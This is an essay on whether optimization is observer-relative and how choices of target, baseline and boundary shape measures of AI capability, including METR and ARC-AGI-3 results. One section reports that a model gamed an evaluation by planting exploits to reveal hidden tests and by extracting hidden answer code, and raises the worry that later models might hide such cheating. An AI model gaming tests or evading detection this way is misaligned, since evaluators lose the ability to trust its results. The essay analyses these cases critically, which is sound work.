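# Observer-relative accounts of optimization and what they settle about AI alignment

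## What it means to say that optimization is relative to an observer

In AI safety research, an optimizer is, roughly, anything that steers some part of the world into a small set of outcomes and keeps doing so when things get in its way. A chess program steers games towards wins, and a building crew steers timber and bricks towards a house. The idea matters for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them, because much of the worry about advanced AI is about strong optimizers with the wrong aim. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, attributes the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to optimize their environment strongly, but concedes that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and that people mostly "know it when they see it".

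Whether a system optimizes may depend partly on who is describing it. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the line between the two is itself observer-relative. The reply called this an open research question and offered a rough guide that a system is more of an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target from different starting points and despite different obstacles. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, always plays to win, while a raw language model does something quite different when someone changes its prompt. The poster concluded that the difference may be one of degree. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether the difference depends on an observer, because a property such as mass also comes in degrees and doesn't depend on one.

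### Four things the describer supplies

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses the example of a ball in a valley. We can describe the ball as rolling downhill, losing energy to friction and stopping at the bottom. We can also describe the ball and valley together as a system that optimizes for the ball being at the bottom. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that moves from a wide range of states to a small target set of states despite disturbances. The ball and valley meet this definition because the ball ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if it is knocked sideways on the way down. Both descriptions fit the same motion, but the second needs four inputs that nobody can get just by looking at the ball.

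Describing a system as an optimizer requires a *state space*, the set of possible configurations that the describer distinguishes. Flint's ball recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but not from a change of shape, since it would stop rolling if it became a cube. A describer who tracks only position and velocity therefore finds that the ball always reaches the bottom, while one who also tracks shape finds that it does so only from some states.

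Describing a system as an optimizer requires a *target*, the outcomes that the describer takes the system to be optimizing for, given either as a set of states or as an ordering of states from worse to better. The bottom of the valley seems the obvious target here, but it isn't the only possible one. Dovetail points out that for any path a system takes, someone could claim that the exact place it ended up was its target all along. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raises a similar problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He asks how, after flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking string, you know that no mind wanted that very string. Dovetail doesn't think such trivial targets seriously threaten the search for a definition, but it grants that a good definition has to resolve the problem.

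The third input is a *baseline*, the default against which an outcome counts as an achievement. It is usually a probability measure over states, but sometimes it is a guess at what would happen if nobody did anything. Yudkowsky explicitly asks for a baseline, which he calls "unoptimized probabilities", because he measures optimization power by how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be under it. If the baseline for the ball is a random resting place in the valley, finding the ball at the very bottom is surprising and counts as an achievement, but if the baseline is what gravity ordinarily does to balls, the same outcome is expected and doesn't count as one.

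Finally, the observer chooses a *boundary* between the system and its surroundings. Flint adds a robot to the valley and gives it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. When someone puts up a barrier, the robot lifts the ball over it. If the boundary includes the ball, valley and robot, the system has recovered from another disturbance, but if it includes only the ball and valley, the system got stuck and something outside it freed the ball. Flint treats the whole collection as one system, without separating an engine from the object it works on. This avoids the problem of placing a boundary between those two, but someone still has to decide what the system includes.

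### Three claims of different strength

"Optimization is observer-relative" can have at least three meanings, and a writer can easily argue for a weaker one and then rely on a stronger one.

The weakest is a claim about *parameters*. "This system optimizes" is incomplete until someone specifies the four inputs, just as "Maria is tall" is incomplete without a comparison class. Yudkowsky describes the mistake of overlooking such an input in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). An artist called Fred assumes that a bug-eyed monster will prefer human women to its own kind because women have soft skin and the monster's kind has slimy scales. But attractiveness is a function of two arguments, an admirer and an entity, and Fred has unknowingly used himself as the admirer. Once the missing inputs are supplied, such statements have definite answers. We can measure whether Maria is taller than most jockeys,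 and with all four inputs specified, physics determines whether the ball optimizes for the bottom.

A stronger claim, *parity*, is that no setting of the parameters is better than any other. Parity doesn't follow from the need for parameters. "Twice as hot", for example, needs a zero point, and thermodynamics provides one that isn't arbitrary, absolute zero. But someone who knew only the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales could reasonably have thought that every zero was arbitrary. Optimization may or may not have a similar non-arbitrary setting.

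In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) move rather quickly from the claim that agency depends on a frame to the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that any measurement of it requires a frame, meaning the full set of choices relative to which a system counts as an agent. One of their examples is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can describe it as having the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so the observer needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. This is good support for the claim that agency depends on a frame, but the existence of several plausible frames does not show that they are all equally good. Abel and colleagues themselves ask how to pick an appropriate frame and say it is unclear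 which principles are defensible. They mention predictive usefulness, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as a candidate. If some such principle held up, the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary.

The strongest claim is that there is *no fact of the matter* about whether a system optimizes. Parity does not imply this. A train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and is stationary relative to its passengers. Neither frame is privileged in physics, but both speeds are facts. Anyone who knows how the frames are related can calculate one speed from the other, and whether the train hits the buffers is the same in both frames. Someone could likewise fully accept parity for optimization and still think there are plenty of facts about it, including one for each setting of the inputs and anything that stays the same across settings.

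### Searle's screwdriver

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) distinguished *intrinsic* features of the world, which exist whatever anyone thinks of them, from *observer-relative* features, which exist only relative to people who use or regard a thing in a certain way. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or think of it as one. Searle's rough test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. He makes an exception for the attitudes themselves, because it is an intrinsic fact about people that they regard the object as a screwdriver.

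Searle thought that observer-relative statements could be objectively true or false, as "that object is a paperweight" and "earthquakes are bad for real estate values" are. "The moon is beautiful tonight" is both observer-relative and subjective. Because these two properties are separate, showing that optimization is observer-relative would not show it to be subjective or arbitrary. The term also requires slightly less here than in Searle's usage. A statement about a system is observer-relative here if it is true only given the choices of whoever describes the system. Someone has to name the bottom of the valley as the target, but nobody has to use the valley for anything or want the ball to be there.

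Searle's treatment of functions comes closest to the case of optimization, because a function, like a target, sorts outcomes into better and worse. On his view, it is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, but calling this its *function* adds a value that people place on survival. If people thought it most important to glorify God by making thumping noises, a noisier heart would be a better heart, even though no physical fact about hearts would have changed. He knew that many biologists and philosophers disagree. Larry Wright had proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there, and Searle admitted that this analysis, if correct, would remove the observer-relativity. He objected that it would give colds the function of spreading cold germs, and that causes alone leave out the difference between a healthy heart and a diseased one. Attempts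 to ground optimization in physics alone have the same structure as Wright's analysis, so both objections are worth testing against them.

In his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argued that people assign computation to physical systems rather than discover it in them. On the textbook definition, he said, the wall behind his back is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the right structure. He concluded that there could never be a fact of the matter of the sort cognitive scientists were looking for, meaning one *intrinsic to the physics*. Readers can mistake this for the strongest claim, that there is no fact at all. Searle allowed that someone might discover in a brain a pattern that matches a running program, and he thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He also put thermostats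 in a different class from computers, because a thermostat, like a carburettor, has to produce certain physical effects and so cannot be made from just any material.

Physics limits how an observer can describe a thing more in some cases than in others. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* (Kroes, 2003) compares a screwdriver with a ten-dollar bill. The bill works as money because people collectively accept it, not because of anything about the paper, whereas the screwdriver works because of its physical structure. Kroes objects that physical capacity is not sufficient, since a coin can also turn a screw without being a screwdriver, and that Searle has no satisfactory account of what else is required. Optimization seems to me much more like the screwdriver than the bill.

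Optimization is more like a screwdriver than a banknote, because physical facts limit what observers can make true by agreeing on it. No amount of agreement will make a ball on flat ground roll to a chosen spot. But the same behavior can fit more than one target. A ball that stops at the bottom of a valley fits the target "be at the bottom" and the target "be at rest" equally well.

### The questions at stake, and a test for answers to them

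Four questions in alignment depend, or seem to depend, on treating an AI system as an optimizer:

1. Will a capable system do serious harm?
2. Will it tend to seek power? David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, traces this worry to the idea that power is an instrumentally convergent goal, roughly one that a wide variety of agents will find useful for whatever else they are after.
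3. What is it after? A developer who asks this assumes that the system has a target to find.
4. Can people correct it without being manipulated by it? To call an influence manipulation, one needs some idea of what people would have chosen otherwise, which is a baseline again.

If optimization is observer-relative, these questions might go away, or they might come back under other names. To tell which has happened, we need a standard for when a question is really gone. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Dissolving the Question* (2008), using the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. The two sides agree about everything they could observe, since both accept that there are pressure waves in the air and that nobody has the experience of hearing. Yudkowsky thinks it is correct to call the dispute empty for this reason, but that doing so doesn't explain why the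 two sides felt they were disagreeing. He suggests, as a metaphor rather than as neuroscience, that the mind works like a network with a central unit for "sound" connected to the features that usually go with it. Even when every feature has a known value, the central unit has none, and people experience the gap as an open question. Once they understand this, they have nothing left to ask about the tree. He applies the same standard to free will, arguing that a proof that it is impossible does not explain what goes on in the head of a person who believes in it.

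Yudkowsky considers a question dissolved when no feeling of a question remains. This test is too weak for practical purposes, because people stop feeling puzzled for many reasons, and explaining why people would feel they had free will even if they lacked it does not show that they lack it. For alignment, a *dissolution* must explain why the question seemed to have one answer and also provide guidance for every decision that depended on the question. Dropping the question while somebody still has to make those decisions is a *dismissal*.

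We can dissolve the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one hears it by answering the practical questions behind it. A logger wondering about ear protection needs to know whether anyone will be within earshot, and a biologist who left a recorder in the forest needs to know about pressure waves. Neither also needs to know whether it was really a sound. A philosopher who only proves that free will is incoherent has dismissed the question of free will without dissolving it, because a judge still has to decide how to sentence a defendant.

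The explanatory half is fairly easy for the question "is this system an optimizer?" Nearly everyone assumes much the same state space, target, baseline and boundary for thermostats and chess programs, and an input that everyone supplies alike is easy to overlook, as Fred overlooked his own place in the formula. The decisions are harder. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to leave an AI system running overnight with access to her company's servers, and a colleague tells her that whether it is optimizing depends on who describes it. He may be right, but that doesn't tell her whether to switch it off.

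## How the measured amount of optimization depends on target, baseline and boundary

The engineer's colleague would have a stronger case if redescribing the AI system could make it look as strong or as weak as anyone pleased. We can partly calculate how far redescription can go. Using a well-known numerical measure of optimization, we can change the describer's choices one at a time and see how the number changes.

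### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* measures, in bits, how improbable it is to do at least as well as a system did. He counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share, so each halving of the share adds one bit.

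Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, a share of 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score zero, because every outcome is at least as good as it. *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post asking for a more rigorous definition, repeats a community wiki's example of a result that would take a million random tries to match, which scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the improbabilities get so large. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

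Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of proposals, replaces the count with an explicit baseline, a default probability distribution over outcomes. The formula becomes:

optimization power of x = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

A score of 2 bits now means that the default probability of doing this well was 1/4. The formula also works when there are infinitely many outcomes and nobody can count them. And it makes plain that counting was a baseline all along, one that depends on how the describer divides up the state space. If she splits the worst of the eight outcomes into nine kinds of failure, there are sixteen outcomes, and the second best scores 3 bits instead of 2 although nothing in the world has changed. (Adding an irrelevant dimension that splits every outcome into equally many parts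 would leave the share as it was.)

For the many systems whose results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the score over the outcomes an action might produce. A system that gets the best of eight outcomes half the time and the worst the other half averages 1.5 bits.

Yudkowsky reads the score as how surprised we would be by the outcome if we believed no optimizer was present, and he concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers. A commenter thought this repeated a familiar mistake about p-values. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur without one only once in 1,024 times. The commenter was right, because to judge whether an optimizer is present, we also need to know how likely an optimizer would be to produce that outcome,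 which the score doesn't include.

### Whose default?

Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that if the score measures surprise, optimization depends on the observer's ignorance. Somebody who knows exactly how a program works will feel no surprise, so for a person who knew everything there would be no optimizers at all.

The reply in the same discussion was that the baseline describes a world without the optimizer and doesn't predict what the optimizer will do. If a woman opens a lock with 10,000 combinations on her first try, she scores 13.3 bits measured against random turning. Her neighbor knows she has the combination and isn't surprised, but he calculates the same score, because his knowledge about her doesn't change how likely random turning is to open the lock. He would revise the score only if he learned something about the lock, such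 as that it is broken and opens at any number. Estimates of causal effects work the same way, and few people think a drug's effect comes from the doctor's ignorance.

This reply works only once we have settled what the world without the optimizer is like. A commenter pointed out that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert, so getting the same taco should score differently in the two places. The commenter argued that finding the correct default distribution is basically the whole problem. People also tend to use a default that reflects their own abilities. Yudkowsky noticed that a solution that seems obvious to a human gets a high default probability and so counts for few bits, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. Their baseline was what a person finds obvious, and machines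 that did far better than random noise were still below it.

### Attempts to count how good the outcome is

*How to measure optimisation power* argues that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI system whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one, but is only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A commenter replied that such a problem leaves little room for improvement, which isn't a defect of the measure. Both points seem right, and together they mean that a large number of bits isn't enough to show that a system is dangerous, because we also need to know how much the extra bits improve the solution.

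The natural repair is to use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The zero and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale, so a good measure shouldn't change when someone adds a constant to every utility or multiplies them all by ten. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests calculating how far the default's expected utility is above the utility of the worst outcome, finding the fraction of this difference that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and taking the negative logarithm of that fraction. Measuring utility from the worst outcome removes the dependence on the zero, and taking a ratio removes the dependence on the unit.

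The measure does less well on the problem that motivated it. The idea in the post was that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0, the worst contributes no utility above the minimum, so the top two contribute all of it. The fraction is then 1, and reaching the second best scores zero bits. It also scores zero when the utilities are 10, 1 and 0. Reaching the best outcome scores 0.93 bits in the first case and only 0.14 in the second, although it exceeds the second best by much more in the second case.

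The post itself abandons the measure for a different reason: the score depends on which outcome we take to be the worst, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. By our calculation, as an invented worst outcome gets worse, all the real outcomes end up about equally far above it, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one, so 0.14 bits becomes about 1.6. The post claims instead that inventing such an outcome can push the score as low as one likes. Its objection still holds despite this error, because an outcome that cannot happen changes the score.

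The researcher John Wentworth proposes avoiding the default distribution by turning the utility function into a probability distribution, in which each outcome's probability grows exponentially with its utility. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is then the same as choosing the action whose results take the fewest bits, on average, to describe in a code fitted to that distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that, if the exponential has base two, the number of bits one action saves over another equals its advantage in expected utility. The measure therefore only restates expected utility, and doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in bits even though nobody's preferences change. The post ends without finding a satisfactory measure.

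Working with the ordering alone would let us avoid utilities and defaults. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an introduction to that approach, accepts that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving upwards, but typically not which of two systems is optimizing more strongly. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* finds the same difficulty when outcomes depend on chance. For example, one agent might get the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability, while another gets either the second-best or the fourth-best. If the second agent gets its better result more than half the time, the ordering alone doesn't rank the two agents, because it doesn't specify how much better first is than second compared with the other steps. An ordering of states also doesn't specify when to assess the system. We could require each state to be no worse than the one before, but that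 would exclude an agent that makes things slightly worse in order to do better later, such as a builder who knocks down a wall.

### What survives a change of baseline

In Yudkowsky's measure, the baseline determines how much each step up the ordering of outcomes adds to the measured optimization. Two people who agree on the ordering but use different baselines can therefore measure different amounts of optimization for the same outcome.

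Observers who rank outcomes the same way but use different baselines never put two outcomes in opposite orders by amount of optimization. If outcome y is at least as good as outcome x, then every outcome at least as good as y is also at least as good as x, so no probability distribution can give the first set of outcomes more weight than the second. A better outcome therefore never scores fewer bits under any baseline, though it can score the same number if the baseline gives no weight to outcomes that are at least as good as x but worse than y.

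A change of baseline can raise a score only by a limited amount if the new baseline gives every set of outcomes at least a fraction c of its old probability. The probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved is then at least c times its old value, so the score rises by at most log₂(1/c). This limit is 1 bit if c is a half and about 10 bits if c is a thousandth.

Scores can fall much further than this. If a new baseline gives half its weight to the old one and half to an imagined expert who always gets the best outcome, an achievement that used to score 20 bits now scores about 1, because half of all default attempts would have matched it. To limit a fall, we need the opposite condition, that no set's weight grows by more than some factor. This asymmetry matters for judging AI progress, because a baseline that includes last year's systems can make this year's achievements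 look small, however improbable they would have been without any AI.

Average scores are less stable than scores for single outcomes. Suppose system A always gets the second best of eight outcomes, and system B gets the best or the worst with equal chance. If all eight outcomes are equally likely by default, A scores 2 bits and B averages 1.5. If instead the best outcome has a default probability of 1/1024 and the other seven share the rest equally, A scores about 2.8 bits. B gets 10 bits half the time and zero the other half, so it averages 5 and now scores higher than A.

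| Default probability of the best outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (all eight equally likely) | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 1/36 | 2.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 1/1024 | 2.8 bits | 5 bits |

The best outcome now has 1/128 of its old weight, so the limit on rises allows it at most 7 more bits, and its score goes from 3 to 10. The limit is respected, but it doesn't prevent the swap. Under the equal baseline, moving from second best to best gains 1 bit and dropping from second best to worst loses 2, so B's gamble is a bad one. Under the other baseline, the same gamble stands to gain 7.2 bits and lose 2.8. The systems are level when the default probability of the best outcome is 1/36. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* observes that once we use bits to compare agents like this, we have turned optimization into the maximization of a reward. Choosing the baseline therefore also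 sets the reward, though the person choosing may not notice.

Some comparisons between systems hold under every baseline. One system *stochastically dominates* another if, for every rank in the ordering of outcomes, it is at least as likely as the other to reach that rank or higher. Because scores never fall as outcomes improve, the dominant system's average score is at least as high as the other's, whichever baseline is used.

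If neither system dominates, there is always one baseline that makes A score higher and another that makes B score higher. A must be more likely than B to reach some rank. A wins under a baseline in which almost every attempt ends just below that rank and a few get the very best outcome. All outcomes at the rank or above then have the same high score and all those below it score zero, so the system more likely to reach the rank wins. A similar baseline, built around a rank that B is more likely to reach, makes B win. In the example, B is more likely to get the best outcome, and A is more likely to get at least the second best.

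Suppose the engineer orders outcomes by how much control of the company's servers an AI system gains, and a new version is at least as likely as the old one to reach any given level of control. Then no choice of baseline will make the new version the weaker of the two, and her colleague's remark gives her no reason to doubt the comparison. If instead the new version usually gains moderate control while the old one occasionally gains full control, the comparison in bits depends on the baseline. In that case, she would do better to estimate how much damage each level of control would allow than to compare bits.

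Changing the *target* has no such limits. With eight equally likely outcomes, a system that reached the best one scores 3 bits, but its score drops to zero if we reverse the ordering. Any of the eight outcomes scores 3 bits if it is ranked first. Finding out which ordering a system follows is a separate problem, which evaluators of AI systems usually avoid by fixing an ordering in advance.

### Scoring a cheat

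Yudkowsky offered exact optimization power as a standard for rougher methods to approximate, and didn't expect anyone to calculate it for most real problems. Evaluators don't report their results in bits, but they still have to choose a target, a baseline and a boundary. In 2026 these choices sometimes changed the results more than switching models did.

In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human.

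Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some cases, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same software.

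An evaluator then has to decide where a successful cheat belongs in the ordering of outcomes. METR's standard practice is to count it as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting cheats as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR also tried discarding those attempts, which changes the data used rather than the target. That gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The model's behavior is the same in all three calculations, but the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest.

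METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement, and the suite cannot give reliable figures near 270 hours. They are still useful for specific questions. A manager who would reject work that a model got by cheating should use the 11.3-hour figure and allow for its wide interval. If she only needs to know whether the model can do tasks of two or three hours at least half the time, all three treatments suggest that it can. Someone responsible for the test servers' security can learn more from the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, which shows how often this model passed by methods its testers had forbidden.

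The strict figure also has a weakness. METR can count as failures only the cheats it detects, so a model that hid its cheating better would score higher. A similar concern applies to METR's safety findings. METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

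METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, which was the question that mattered most. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. This evidence suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The judgement doesn't require choosing among the three figures, but it depends partly on evidence from the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

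Newer figures don't settle which of the three was right for Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, gives recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a horizon of about one work week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The new suite has longer tasks than the old one.

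Most tasks in METR's earlier suites had an answer that a computer could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR now also asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone measuring how capable these models are therefore has to specify whether an automatic check or an expert's judgement decides what counts as a better result. A company can rely on the week-long horizon much more when handing over well-specified programming work than when asking a model to choose the company's next research project.

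### Where the model ends

The score in bits is assigned to an outcome and credited jointly to everything inside the boundary. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits. This looks absurd if the boundary contains only the person pressing the button, but seems reasonable if it also contains whoever built the buttons.

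Commenters on *How to measure optimisation power* found the same problem with exhaustive search, which tries every option in turn. Given unlimited time, it finds the best outcome and gets the highest possible score, but it may score zero if someone is going to destroy the machine in a year. One commenter concluded that the score makes sense for a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, but not for an algorithm alone. Yudkowsky had similarly observed that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, built it once and benefited in every later game, while the machine had to search for good moves again in each one.

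For AI models, the boundary problem is mostly about the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its task and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

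The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but most of the gap between them comes from OpenAI's features. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with those features. Across all settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the features, even with reasoning turned off. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

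A change of boundary can also reverse a ranking, much as a change of baseline did for systems A and B. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, far behind the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With two settings on, one retaining reasoning and the other condensing conversations, OpenAI got 38.3% from Sol and claimed the lead. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the result isn't directly comparable with the official scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so OpenAI presumably started from a different figure. The harness's effect on the score is still hard to doubt. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

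Comparing scores across boundaries can badly mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score was obtained with OpenAI's features and the second with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol but not near perfection.

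ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses, treating each way of drawing the boundary as the answer to a different question. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, allows general settings that every customer can use but rules out software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University that supports this distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a hand-made harness and zero in an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the familiar game evidently came from the people who wrote the harness, and it didn't carry over.

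The standard score is probably the better starting point for a buyer who plans to write her own software around a model, and the higher score is better for one who will use OpenAI's service as is. The higher score is also the safer guide for estimating how much harm a model could do, because someone misusing the model can turn on the same general settings as any other customer. Neither score supports conclusions about open-ended real-world work, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

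The gap remained in December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with its maker's features and 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%, so GPT-6.2 Astra did not lead under equal conditions.

### Better than what?

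Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on a baseline, because they compare the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes. When the benchmark came out in March, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The score for a level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore gets 1%.

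In its report on Astra, ARC Prize compared the model with the median player among those who completed each level. At the maximum reasoning setting, with OpenAI's features on, Astra used fewer actions than this player on 96% of levels. The result depends on which player is the baseline. Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 10 actions, and the median player and the model each take 20. The model gets full marks against the median player but only 25% against the second-best. Leaving out the people who never finished also makes the median player more skilled than the median person who tried. Somebody who wants to know whether a model can replace an average worker on tasks like these needs a median baseline, perhaps one that includes the people who gave up, but needs a stronger player as the baseline to know whether it can replace the best workers.

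Somebody picks the baseline in all of these cases, but they don't always have to guess its value. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues compared people who had a language model's help with biology laboratory work to people who had only internet access. They chose internet access alone as the baseline, then observed how the people in that group did. A control group therefore provides experimental values for Yudkowsky's "unoptimized probabilities," which people usually have to imagine.

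The trial found no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed the whole sequence of tasks. This helps a regulator who wants to know how much a language model adds for a novice who can already search the web, as most people reached by a release can. It doesn't tell her how much the model adds for someone who would otherwise have no help. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people succeed without help, 5% succeed with the internet, and 5% succeed with a language model. The model then adds nothing to the internet but makes success five times as likely as with no help. If she is deciding how closely to guard dangerous materials, the success rate itself matters more than either comparison, because a novice who succeeds is equally dangerous whichever source he learned from.

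Such a baseline can also go out of date. If search engines answer questions with language models, people with "internet access alone" are also getting a language model's help, and the difference between the groups will shrink even if the models improve. The trial used models from mid-2025. A regulator deciding about a model released at the end of 2026 would need a new trial and would have to decide again what the control group may use.

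## Grounding optimization in physical dynamics

Every score in bits compares an outcome with a default that somebody has to choose. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* seems to avoid that choice. Flint asks whether a system still moves toward the same outcome after somebody pushes it, whereas Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the outcome was. Anyone can push a ball and watch where it goes, so Flint's definition appears to make optimization an ordinary physical fact.

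### Flint's definition in use

Flint calls the state space a *configuration space*. The larger set of states from which a system moves into its target set is its *basin of attraction*. To test a system, we disturb it on its way to the target set and check whether it still heads there. A crew building a house in a sealed chamber passes, because if someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts up another the next day. A tree passes too, since it can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts the old one off at the base.

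Flint's opening example is a program that finds the square root of two. It stores an estimate x and adjusts it to minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero at the square root of two. Starting from x = 1, the program repeatedly calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of that amount. If someone pauses the program and overwrites x, the next step starts to correct the change, and the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer if someone overwrote their variables partway through.

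The basin is smaller than Flint takes it to be, which is every number the computer can store. From a negative start close to zero, the estimate goes to minus the square root of two, which minimizes the function equally well. At zero, the slope is zero, so the program stops at once. A start of 20 overshoots to −11.8 and also ends at the negative root. From any start above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the estimate never settles. The program still meets the definition, because every start between 0 and about 15.8 leads to the positive root. But once Flint had chosen the program, the variable and the target, the basin was fixed by arithmetic and was no longer his to choose.

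A later review posted under the essay called the requirement about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will by definition reach the target. This is right when the disturbance changes only variables that the describer tracks. A barrier across the valley changes neither the ball's position nor its velocity, so a describer who tracks only those two has to test for barriers separately or add them to the state space.

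Flint grades optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large. A self-driving car recovers if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone scrambles the memory that holds its code. *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part it works on. The division is clear for a robot moving a vase but not for a tree. One commenter objected that a well-designed AI would survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk and would still be the part that optimizes everything around it. Flint agreed that duality is not a good sign of whether a system contains something like an AI.

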